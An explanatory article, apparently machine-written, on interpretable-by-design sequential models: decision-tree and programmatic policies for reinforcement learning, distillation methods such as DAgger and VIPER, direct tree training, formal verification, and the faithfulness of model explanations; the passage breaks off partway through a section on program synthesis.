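# Interpretable-by-design models for sequential decisions and sequence prediction

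## What makes a sequential model interpretable by design?

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how people can understand and check what machine-learning models compute. Many of these models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very large number of learned weights, and nobody can tell why a network produced an output by reading its weights. Researchers address this problem in two broad ways. They can use a separate method to explain a network that has already been trained, which is called post-hoc explanation, or they can build a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that the model computes its output with the same parts a person reads to understand it.

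Most work in the field concerns models that make isolated judgements, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The same questions, and a few harder ones, apply to models that choose actions step by step or predict the next item in a series.

### Acting and predicting step by step

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called an agent, to act by trial and error. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a standard exercise called cart-pole in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of open problems. A joint attaches a pole to a cart that moves along a horizontal track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright. The state at any moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of the pole's tip. The agent has two possible actions, pushing the cart left or right. After each push, it receives a new state and a reward, a number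 that scores the result. In the usual version, it gets one point for every time step the pole stays up.

The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over time, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after r₀ adds only about 0.35 to the return. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Many training methods also estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

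A policy can be a neural network or a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state with an action at the end of each branch. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a small learned tree for cart-pole and plot its actions against the pole's angle and tip velocity. The plot clearly shows that the policy treats left and right differently. This isn't a defect, since many asymmetric policies balance the pole well, but a reader can easily see this kind of fact in a tree and would have to look for it in a network.

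A sequence model predicts the next or later items of a series, such as words or hourly measurements. Suppose the word "strong" appears 100 times in a collection of text, and "coffee" follows it 30 times. A table of such counts is a simple sequence model. Given "strong", it assigns "coffee" a probability of 0.3, and anyone can check the counts behind that number. To produce a longer text, a program picks a word, appends it, and uses the table again to pick the next one. A large language model also generates text this way, but a neural network computes the probabilities from a long stretch of preceding text. Its predictions are far better, but there is no table of counts to explain each probability.

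### Explaining afterwards or building it in

Some post-hoc methods produce a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions of the input that most influence an output. Others build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated model being explained. Still others generate a sentence justifying the output, or intervene on a network's internal components and measure how the output changes.

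Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, separate these from interpretable designs by a test they call causal necessity. The readable components must lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. The cart-pole tree passes this test because changing one of its questions from "is the angle above zero?" to "is the angle above five degrees?" changes how the agent pushes when the pole leans by three degrees. A saliency map fails because redrawing it has no effect on the network's output.

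Distillation means training a simple model to imitate a complex one. The result is interpretable by design only if the simple model makes the decisions. For example, if engineers distil a network into a tree and let the tree control the cart, the tree is the policy and every branch of it is on the computation path. The same tree is a post-hoc explanation if the network keeps control.

Some designs pass the test only in part. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named quantities that information must pass through to reach the model's output. Because these quantities may leave out something useful, some designers add a side channel, which lets information reach the output without passing through the readable part. Gao and colleagues still count such models as interpretable by design, but describe them as giving up some structural fidelity for capability. Causal necessity therefore shows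 that the readable part matters to the output, but how much of the output it accounts for must be measured separately.

In practice, designing for readability means restricting what the training procedure may produce. Rudin and colleagues write the general problem as a search for the model f that minimises

average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f),

subject to whatever hard constraints the domain calls for. The loss measures errors, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for readability. The penalty might be the number of leaves in a tree. If each leaf costs 0.01, training will add a leaf only where it removes at least one percentage point of error. For an agent, low expected return takes the place of errors. There is no universal penalty, because what counts as readable differs between a table of medical records and a photograph.

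### Models that write explanations of themselves

A language model can also explain its answers in fluent prose, but generating explanations does not make its architecture explainable. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups such systems by whether the answer comes first, the explanation comes first, or one model produces both together. When the explanation comes first, the model takes it as input, so the answer can depend on it. Editing the explanation might then change the answer, which would partly satisfy the causal test, but the step from explanation to answer still runs through an opaque network.

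Whether such an explanation is good depends on its purpose. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example of a plausible explanation that omits the change that altered a model's answer. They gave a language model with 72 billion parameters a short text about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8% of its probability on "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the matter. When they inserted the word "greyish" before "building",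 the model put 93.8% on the answer that he is outdoors. It explained that the man is sweeping the ground, which implies being outside. Most readers would accept that explanation, but it doesn't mention "greyish", the only word added, and the man was sweeping the ground in the original text too.

Siegel and colleagues ran this kind of test on 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful. If an explanation omits a word that flipped the answer, that is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. But the test can't establish that an explanation is faithful, because one that contains the word may still be wrong about everything else.

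An explanation can also be faithful to the model but implausible. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. A readable version of that model would contain the rule "asthma lowers the risk", which sounds absurd to a physician. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. The rule is valuable because its implausibility would alert a hospital before it used the model to decide who could wait.

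Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither human ratings nor improved user performance can measure faithfulness. Ratings fail because people judge explanations by how convincing they are. To show why performance fails, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach for most methods, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

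A third property, simulatability, belongs to models rather than to explanations. A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output from its input by hand. Lipton adds that this should take a reasonable time, and that for a decision tree both the size of the whole tree and the length of the path to a single decision matter. A balanced tree with 511 questions needs only nine answers to reach any one action, so a patient reader can trace a single decision in a minute, but holding the whole tree in mind is much harder. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. A tree ten times deeper would still give a faithful account of each decision, because the path through the tree is the computation, but no one could grasp the whole tree. Lipton concludes that trees, rule lists and linear models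 are not inherently readable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy tree.

### The argument for readable models and the reply to it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanation. She focused on systems used in courts and hospitals, and her argument has two parts.

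The first is that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation agreed with the original model everywhere, one could discard the original and keep the explanation. An explanation that agrees on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even a surrogate that agrees closely with the original can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. That correlation could appear in a linear model as an effect of race.

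The second part of the argument is that an opaque model is often no more accurate than an interpretable one. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin argues that this is typical wherever the data consist of meaningful, structured features, and that a readable model is often more accurate in the end because analysts can spot mistakes in their data. She suggests a rule that no one may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model exists. She acknowledges that interpretable models take more expertise to build and that finding the best one is a computationally hard problem.

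The first argument is strongest against surrogates. An experiment that changes one component inside a network and records the effect can establish a fact about the network without imitating all of it. Gao and colleagues accept that such experiments are more faithful locally, but object that the findings are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

The standard reply to the second part of the argument is that post-hoc methods work on the systems people want to use. Lipton notes that these methods allow interpretation after the fact without reducing predictive performance, and worries that demanding transparency could rule out models that would improve health care. Today's strongest language models are opaque networks, and post-hoc methods can be applied to them without modifying them.

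This reply was a strong one for sequential models in 2021, when Rudin and colleagues surveyed the field. They knew of no general method for producing interpretable agents that performed as well as deep reinforcement learning, and they listed as an open question when an equally good interpretable policy exists. Rudin's evidence came from tables of meaningful features. The four numbers that describe the state in cart-pole fit that description, but the pixels of a video game don't. Gao and colleagues report that newer designs have made interpretability compatible with competitive performance in large language models, though they also describe bottleneck models that lose accuracy and one transparent architecture that trains poorly as it grows. The disagreement seems to be about whether an interpretable model of equal performance can be found, which has to be settled task by task.

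Jacovi and Goldberg raise a different objection, which applies even where Rudin is right about accuracy. They argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim about a model that someone has to check. For example, many language models use attention weights to set how much each input word counts. These weights are part of the computation, and researchers once treated them as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they faithfully show how the model reaches its output.

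### What a sequence adds

Both sides of this debate mostly had classifiers in mind. One complication of acting or predicting in sequence is that consequences arrive late. In cart-pole, a push that steadies the pole now may help to run the cart off the end of its track many steps later. A decision tree shows when the agent pushes right, but not what the push is supposed to achieve. Rudin and colleagues describe a system for type 1 diabetes that reads a patient's glucose, injects insulin and earns rewards according to blood sugar. A clinician who questions a dose probably wants to know what it will do over the next few hours, and "glucose was above the threshold" does not answer that. They also list as an open problem whether a readable model can capture longer-term consequences.

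Memory is a second complication. Without the two velocities in the cart-pole state, a single snapshot doesn't show which way the pole is swinging. The snapshot is then only an observation, which is partial information about the state, and the agent has to combine it with earlier ones. A network that does this carries a learned summary of the past from step to step. An explanation that refers only to the current input will miss what the summary contributes, and the summary is usually a list of unlabelled numbers.

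The model's outputs also affect its later inputs. Each push moves the cart, and each word a language model produces becomes part of the text it continues, whereas a verdict on one scan doesn't change the next scan. This is a particular problem for surrogates. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that an imitator learns only from states the original agent encountered, so it may fail in new ones. If the earlier surrogate, which agrees with its original 90% of the time, made mistakes independently, it would have about a 35% chance of agreeing ten times in a row. One wrong push may also put it in a state the original never encountered, where it has no examples to follow.

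An explanation of an agent's behaviour may concern one action, the whole policy, or the goal. For one action, the explanation might be that the agent pushed right because the pole was leaning right and falling. For the whole policy, it is the entire tree, including its lopsidedness. The tree does not contain the goal, since an agent that gets a point for every upright step and one that gets a penalty for every fall could learn identical trees. Explaining a choice by its goal therefore requires the rewards. Reward decomposition, for example, splits the agent's expected return into named kinds of reward, so that a person can see which kind favoured one action over another. For a forecaster, explanations usually concern a single forecast or the whole model.

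### How surveys sort the methods

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning disagree on how to classify its methods. Early surveys borrowed the general categories of explainable AI, which separate models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc explanations, and local explanations (of one decision) from global ones (of the whole model). In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that these categories ignore rewards and policies, which set reinforcement learning apart. The largest recent review, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), covers more than 250 papers and classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it.

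| Survey | Basis of the division | Main classes |
|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | The part of the agent that the method explains | Features behind single actions; the learning process and the decision problem; long-term behaviour |
| Qing and colleagues | The component of reinforcement learning that becomes explainable | Agent model; reward; state; task |
| Saulières | The target of the explanation, then the means | Whole policy; a sequence of interactions; a single action |

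The same kind of model can be classified in different ways. Milani and colleagues classify decision-tree policies as explanations of the features behind single actions, because a reader can query the tree about any one choice. Saulières classifies them as explanations of whole policies, arguing that the tree is the main product and explanations of single actions follow from it. Qing and colleagues criticise such overlaps in Milani and colleagues' scheme, where a policy written as a program could count equally as an explanation of features or of long-term behaviour.

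Within his categories, Saulières separates interpretability by design from post-hoc explanation. Among papers that yield a readable policy, he counts 54 that learn it directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque agent. Goals get much less attention. Qing and colleagues describe a framework by Dazeley and others that includes an agent's goals, expectations and dispositions, and observe that most existing methods deal only with what the agent perceived and why it acted.

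## How is a decision tree trained to choose actions?

A tree that balances the pole in cart-pole can be very small. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, show one with two levels of questions. The top question is whether the pole is turning left or right. The question below it, in both branches, is whether the pole leans left or right. Each of the four paths ends in an action:

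| | Pole leans left | Pole leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Pole is turning left | push left | push right |
| Pole is turning right | push left | push right |

If the pole leans three degrees to the right and is turning further right, the top question leads to the bottom row of the table, the next question to its right-hand column, and the agent pushes the cart right. The cart moves under the pole and tips it back to the left. The rows look the same because the two branches are almost equal, as Vos and Verwer point out, so the tree is close to a single rule of pushing toward the side on which the pole leans. Neither question concerns the cart's position, so a reader can also see that the tree would not steer the cart back from the end of its track.

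Harder tasks need larger trees. Vos and Verwer also trained a tree, capped at 32 leaves, for a version of cart-pole in which the pole starts out hanging down and the agent earns more for staying near the centre. The first questions in that tree are about the cart's position, and the branches for the two ends of the track mirror each other. Vos and Verwer explain those branches but say the whole tree may be too large to interpret exactly.

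### Why gradient descent fails on a tree

Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. They compute how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then shift all the weights a little in the directions that lower it. This works because a network's output varies smoothly with its weights, whereas a tree's output changes in jumps. Suppose a tree tests whether the angle is above zero, and the pole leans by three degrees. Raising the threshold from zero to one degree doesn't change the action, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to decide which way to move the threshold. Raising it past three degrees abruptly switches the action. The choice of which quantity to test is also discrete, because an ordinary tree has no intermediate option between testing the angle and testing the cart's speed.

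Trees are also unstable to train. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that a new split near the top can send many states down different paths. The instability is worse in reinforcement learning because the states an agent meets change along with its policy.

The standard algorithm for building a tree, CART, does not use gradients. It starts with examples labelled with the right answers, tries many possible questions, keeps the one that best separates the answers, and repeats this within each resulting group. CART chooses each question without considering later ones, and Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that this often produces worse trees than optimising all the questions together. Finding the best possible tree policy is NP-hard in general, according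 to *SPOT* (2025), a paper on optimising such policies, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

A more basic problem for CART is that an agent has no list of correct actions to learn from, only rewards that may come long after the actions that earned them. Researchers have therefore either taken the correct actions from a network that has already learned the task or looked for a substitute for the gradient that trees lack.

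### Copying a trained network

The simplest way to distil a policy is behaviour cloning. Engineers run a trained network, the expert, on the task and record each state with the action the expert takes. They then fit a tree, the student, to those pairs. The student's weakness, like any surrogate's, is that it has no examples from states the expert never visited.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how mistakes can compound when a student learns to imitate an expert. Let ε be the student's error rate on the expert's states and T the number of steps. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the student would make about Tε of them. But when one mistake leads to more, the expected number can reach T²ε. For a run of 500 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is about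 0.5 in the first case and up to 250 in the second.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects examples in the places where the student ends up:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student and record the states it visits.
3. Look up the action the expert would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new student on the whole collection.
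5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that does best in a final check.

If a student lets the pole lean too far, the next round of training includes the expert's action for that situation. Ross and colleagues prove that the student then earns at most about uTε less reward than the expert, where ε is the student's error rate on the states it visits and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This loss grows only in proportion to T as long as the expert can recover quickly. If a single wrong action can forfeit all later reward, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behaviour cloning.

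DAgger also needs an expert that is always available to label new states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) treats this as DAgger's main drawback and proposes a way to train a readable policy from stored experience. The method gives extra weight to moments when the choice of action matters. The motivating example is financial trading, where buying or not buying an asset usually makes little difference and most of the profit depends on a few large price changes.

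Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, had already built a similar idea into DAgger. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state the weight

w(s) = V*(s) − min_a Q*(s, a).

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. V*(s) is the expected return from following the expert from s onward, and min_a selects the action with the lowest Q*(s, a). The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst action in s instead of the expert's. In each round, VIPER samples a new training set from the collected examples, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and uses CART to fit a tree to it.

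Two cart-pole states with invented numbers show the effect. In state A the pole is nearly upright, and in state B it is about to fall to the right.

| State | Q* for push left | Q* for push right | V* | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nearly upright | 199 | 198 | 199 | 1 |
| B: about to fall right | 5 | 150 | 150 | 145 |

Suppose the examples include 100 states like A and one like B, and the tree is so small that it must give all of them the same action. Pushing left differs from the expert's action only once but loses 145 points, while pushing right differs 100 times but loses only 100 points in total. DAgger with ordinary error counting would choose left. In VIPER's resampled training set, states like B make up 145 of every 245 draws, or 59%, so CART chooses right.

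Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap between agreeing with the expert and earning reward can be extreme. They describe a corridor with a large prize that the agent can reach only by going left and then stepping down at the correct place, and a slightly smaller prize at the far right. A student that always goes left disagrees with the expert in only one state but wins nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees in nearly every state it visits but wins almost as much as the expert.

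The weight is cruder when there are more than two actions, because it treats every mistake as the worst possible one. It also depends on good estimates of Q*. When the expert is a network that outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q*, so the weight reflects how low a probability the network assigns to its least likely action.

### How small are distilled trees?

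Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, using seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle instead of the screen image. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) won every point. The smallest DAgger tree that did so had 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20 out of 21, the VIPER tree had 127 nodes and the DAgger tree had 3,459.

Later work casts doubt on how general this advantage is. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted imitation on the standard version of Pong and found that trees of the same size scored about the same on average. They suggest that the expert's Q-values may have been poorly estimated, or that the weights had less to improve because their own trees used a richer kind of question and limited the number of leaves rather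 than the depth. Marton and colleagues also found little difference between the two methods for small trees. Earlier, in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer agreed that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but found that they still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. The argument for the weights is sound, but the tenfold reduction in tree size in Pong seems to depend on the set-up.

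Walking robots have been much harder to copy than cart-pole. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to reach a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled stronger experts into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. Their tree scored 5,023 on half-cheetah, where its expert scored 8,898, and 1,815 on a two-legged walking task, where the expert scored 3,917. On cart-pole it reached 488 out of 500. Ringer and Tokic attribute the large gaps to the limit on leaves, which is plausible, but a tree with many more than 1,024 leaves would be of little use to a human reader.

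They then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often the running policy passes through each node, removes the least-used nodes, runs the policy again, and undoes any cut that lowers the return too much. On cart-pole, its last step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. The check on return is necessary because a rarely used node may be the one that prevents a fall. On a lunar landing task, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the tree's score from 90% of its expert's to 78%, but some trees with about 120 leaves scored under 60%. Scores varied so much between episodes that small differences between trees mean little.

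### What can be proved about a tree

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees mainly because they are easier to verify than neural networks. A tree divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each box, so a program can check all the states in a box at once.

Bastani and colleagues' most complete proof concerns a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen and a paddle guards the bottom edge. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. They then wrote the ball's motion and the tree's choices as linear inequalities and used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, to look for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, the ball always returns to the upper half, and the same argument applies after each return, so the agent never loses.

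Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found a region of states where the tree's action was clearly bad, so they added a question at the top of the tree that chose a safer action there. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. After either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained. The proof assumes that the ball's motion is known exactly and that the ball has a minimum vertical speed.

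The results for cart-pole are weaker. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree with a single question keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, under a simplified linear model of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright rather than just not falling. Neither the tree nor the network it came from was stable, although both had perfect returns. To prove stability, they had to train another tree from a different expert, a controller from classical control theory, and the proof covers only states in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero.

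No model of the ball's motion was available for Atari Pong, so the test could only measure how far the seven input numbers can shift before the tree's action changes. This took under three seconds for each of five states. On a comparable neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of those states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

### Training the tree directly

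Distillation depends on a good expert, and it optimises one model but deploys another. Direct methods train the tree on rewards. Some early ones kept the questions hard and added them one at a time, but Vos and Verwer note that these methods could never revise a question after adding it. Others made the questions soft. In place of a yes or no, a soft tree computes a proportion, such as

share sent right = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.6 × angle + 0.5 × turning speed.

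If z is 0.4, 60% of the decision goes down the right branch and 40% down the left, and every leaf contributes to the final action probabilities. The output now changes smoothly with the numbers 0.6 and 0.5, so gradient descent can adjust them. But a reader can no longer follow a single path, and each question mixes several quantities.

In 2020, Andrew Silva and colleagues proposed training a soft tree and then hardening it, so that each question uses one quantity, each answer leads down one branch and each leaf gives one action. Hardening can change the policy badly. Suppose the pole has an angle of −0.1 (slightly left) and a turning speed of 0.5 (to the right). In the soft question above, z is 0.19, and most of the decision goes right. If hardening keeps only the angle, the whole decision goes left.

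Marton and colleagues measured this loss on five control tasks. Each score in the table is an average over 25 test episodes from five training runs, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree after hardening | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
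| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

The soft tree balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, but its hardened version balanced it for only 128. Vos and Verwer describe a later method, by Rohan Paleja and colleagues, that reduces this drop in performance but puts linear formulas in the leaves, which makes the tree harder to read.

Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, never softens the questions. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. It runs this policy for 10,000 steps and estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. From these estimates it computes target action probabilities for each visited state. If pushing right in some state had a probability of 0.5 and worked out well, the target might be 0.7. DTPO then uses a version of CART to build a new tree that predicts these targets,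 keeps it if it improves on the old tree, and repeats the process up to 1,500 times. The gradient applies only to the probabilities, which vary smoothly, while CART chooses the questions. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action. This is also a form of hardening, but DTPO tests hardened copies throughout training and returns the best one.

Vos and Verwer compared two tree methods, DTPO and VIPER, with two kinds of neural network on 17 tasks, limiting the trees to 16 leaves. On average, neither tree method was clearly better than the other. DTPO averaged 494 on cart-pole, as good as the better network, while VIPER averaged 367. VIPER did better on a version of Pendulum with two actions, at −207 against −628, and on the larger versions of a maze with slippery ice. VIPER's results follow those of the expert it learns from, a network that estimates Q-values. In a three-dimensional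 navigation task where that network scored 0, VIPER also scored 0. DTPO, which has no expert, scored 49 on that task, close to the 53 of a network trained by a similar method.

SYMPOL, from Marton and colleagues, adjusts the tree's questions by gradient descent. When the agent acts, it uses an ordinary hard tree, in which each question tests one quantity and the answer is rounded to yes or no. When SYMPOL computes the gradient, it skips the rounding and uses the unrounded value between 0 and 1. This method, called a straight-through operator, gives a gradient that isn't strictly correct for the hard tree but often points in a useful direction. Because the tree is hard throughout training, it doesn't need to be converted afterward. To keep training stable, SYMPOL increases the amount of experience it collects between updates 128-fold over a run. A second model, which estimates expected returns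 during training, is still a neural network, but it isn't used to choose actions after training.

SYMPOL's trees could have up to 255 nodes but averaged about 50 after redundant paths were removed. On Pendulum, SYMPOL scored −323, far better than the distilled tree's −854. Marton and colleagues describe it as competitive with networks on most tasks, and their results support this except on Lunar Lander, where the network scored 241 and SYMPOL −57. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree, with as many as 1,024 leaves, later scored 233 on that task. The set-ups differ, but it seems likely that SYMPOL scored poorly there because its trees were small, not because they were trees.

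A small tree can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong thing. Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL on a grid world in which an agent must get around lava to a goal that is always in the top right corner. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. No question in the tree concerned the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one would expect from reading the tree. They then retrained it with random positions, and the new tree contained questions about where the goal was. Neural networks also failed when the layout changed, but to discover this, someone had to think of testing them on a new layout.

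### Which policy does the tree explain?

A tree trained by DTPO or SYMPOL is itself the policy. A distilled tree is the policy only if it replaces the network. Otherwise, it is an approximation that someone has to check against the network.

Marton and colleagues argue that because distillation loses information, people can't be sure they are interpreting the policy. This is true when the tree is used to explain a network that still chooses the actions. If the tree replaces the network, the loss lowers the return, but the tree is still an exact account of the policy in use.

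A tree can earn a good return without describing the network well. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, one lunar landing tree scored 233, while the network it copied scored 149. The tree may be the better policy to deploy, but it can't have accurately reproduced the network's behavior. The tree and network also differed in toy Pong, where the starting position that defeated the VIPER tree did not defeat the original network. Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether other positions would, so their proof that the repaired tree never loses does not apply to the network.

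*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds rule sets to describe a network that continues to choose the actions, and it measures how closely the rules match those actions separately from the return they earn. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, two rules earn the same return as the network. One of them sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the car's position. But across nine tasks, a closer match in actions did not always bring the return closer to the network's, because small differences add up over many steps and lead to different states. Rules meant to explain why a network took a particular action should therefore be judged by how closely they match its actions, and rules meant to replace it by their return.

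### Slanted splits and editable programs

Each question in an ordinary decision tree compares one quantity with a fixed threshold. This works for "is the pole leaning left?" but not for "is the ball above the paddle?", which depends on two positions. On a plot of ball height against paddle height, the boundary between yes and no is a diagonal line, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with many small steps. An oblique split tests a combination of quantities, such as ball height minus paddle height, so it can represent the diagonal with one question.

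INTERPRETER, a distillation method by Kohler and colleagues, uses a restricted kind of oblique split. Each question can test one quantity or the difference between two, such as ball height minus paddle height, which a reader can understand as a distance. ORCAID allows arbitrarily weighted combinations of many quantities, which can make the tree smaller but each question harder to put into words.

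In the submarine game Seaquest, 172 numbers describe the objects on screen. They give 14,706 possible pairwise differences, and tree-building ran out of memory. INTERPRETER therefore drops quantities that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down. In Seaquest, this leaves 54 numbers and 1,431 differences.

With at most 64 nodes, INTERPRETER matched or beat its expert networks on six of eight Atari games. Even large trees with ordinary questions did far worse. INTERPRETER also matched the experts on half-cheetah, but it failed on two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Ringer and Tokic later used the same distillation method with other experts and far more leaves, and still found a large gap between tree and expert on half-cheetah. How closely a tree matches its expert therefore depends partly on how good the expert is.

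INTERPRETER's last step turns the tree into a short Python program of nested if-else statements, which people can edit. Rescuing divers is a goal in the Seaquest manual, but the game gives the agent no reward for bringing them to the surface, so the network and the program both neglected it. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver on board. The share of runs in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

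In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are almost perfectly correlated in normal play, so this does no harm until the opponent behaves differently. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that test. The edited program played as well as before, and its performance did not drop in a modified game where the opponent stands still after each return. An earlier fix for the same fault had required hiding the opponent and training a new network.

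Tennis was too complicated for a single 64-node program to match the expert. Kohler and colleagues split the game by which side of the net the agent was on, distilled a 32-node program for each side, and wrote one extra test to choose between them. The combination did better than a single 64-node program.

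## How can a policy be written as a program or as logical rules?

The Python programs that Kohler and colleagues distilled were decision trees written as nested if-else statements. Programming languages can express more than decision trees. Arithmetic lets a policy calculate an action, such as how hard to press an accelerator, whereas each leaf of an ordinary tree holds one fixed action. Variables let one rule cover many objects, so a rule about "an enemy" works for five enemies as well as for one. Memory lets earlier observations affect the current action.

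Loops let a short program describe many steps. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Karel, a small language for teaching beginners, in which a program controls an agent that walks around a grid. This version has two kinds of loop. "While the front is clear, move" takes the agent to the next wall. A decision tree could produce the same walk, because the agent consults it again at every step. But on an empty grid a tree can't reproduce "move four times, then turn left", because it can't count the steps already taken.

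This extra power means there are more policies to search through. A program's structure, like a tree's, changes in discrete steps, so ordinary gradient descent can't optimize it.

### Searching for a program with a network as guide

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched a small language for programs that could drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Each program receives the recent history of 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. The "peek" operation reads one past value of a sensor, and "fold" combines several, for example by adding up the last five.

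A person first supplies a sketch, which fixes the general shape of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. The racing sketch allowed if-else statements that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that moves a quantity towards a target by adding three terms, for the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. One program that the search found for acceleration amounts to this:

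target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, otherwise 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM now) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − RPM) + 48.79 × (RPM one step ago − RPM now)

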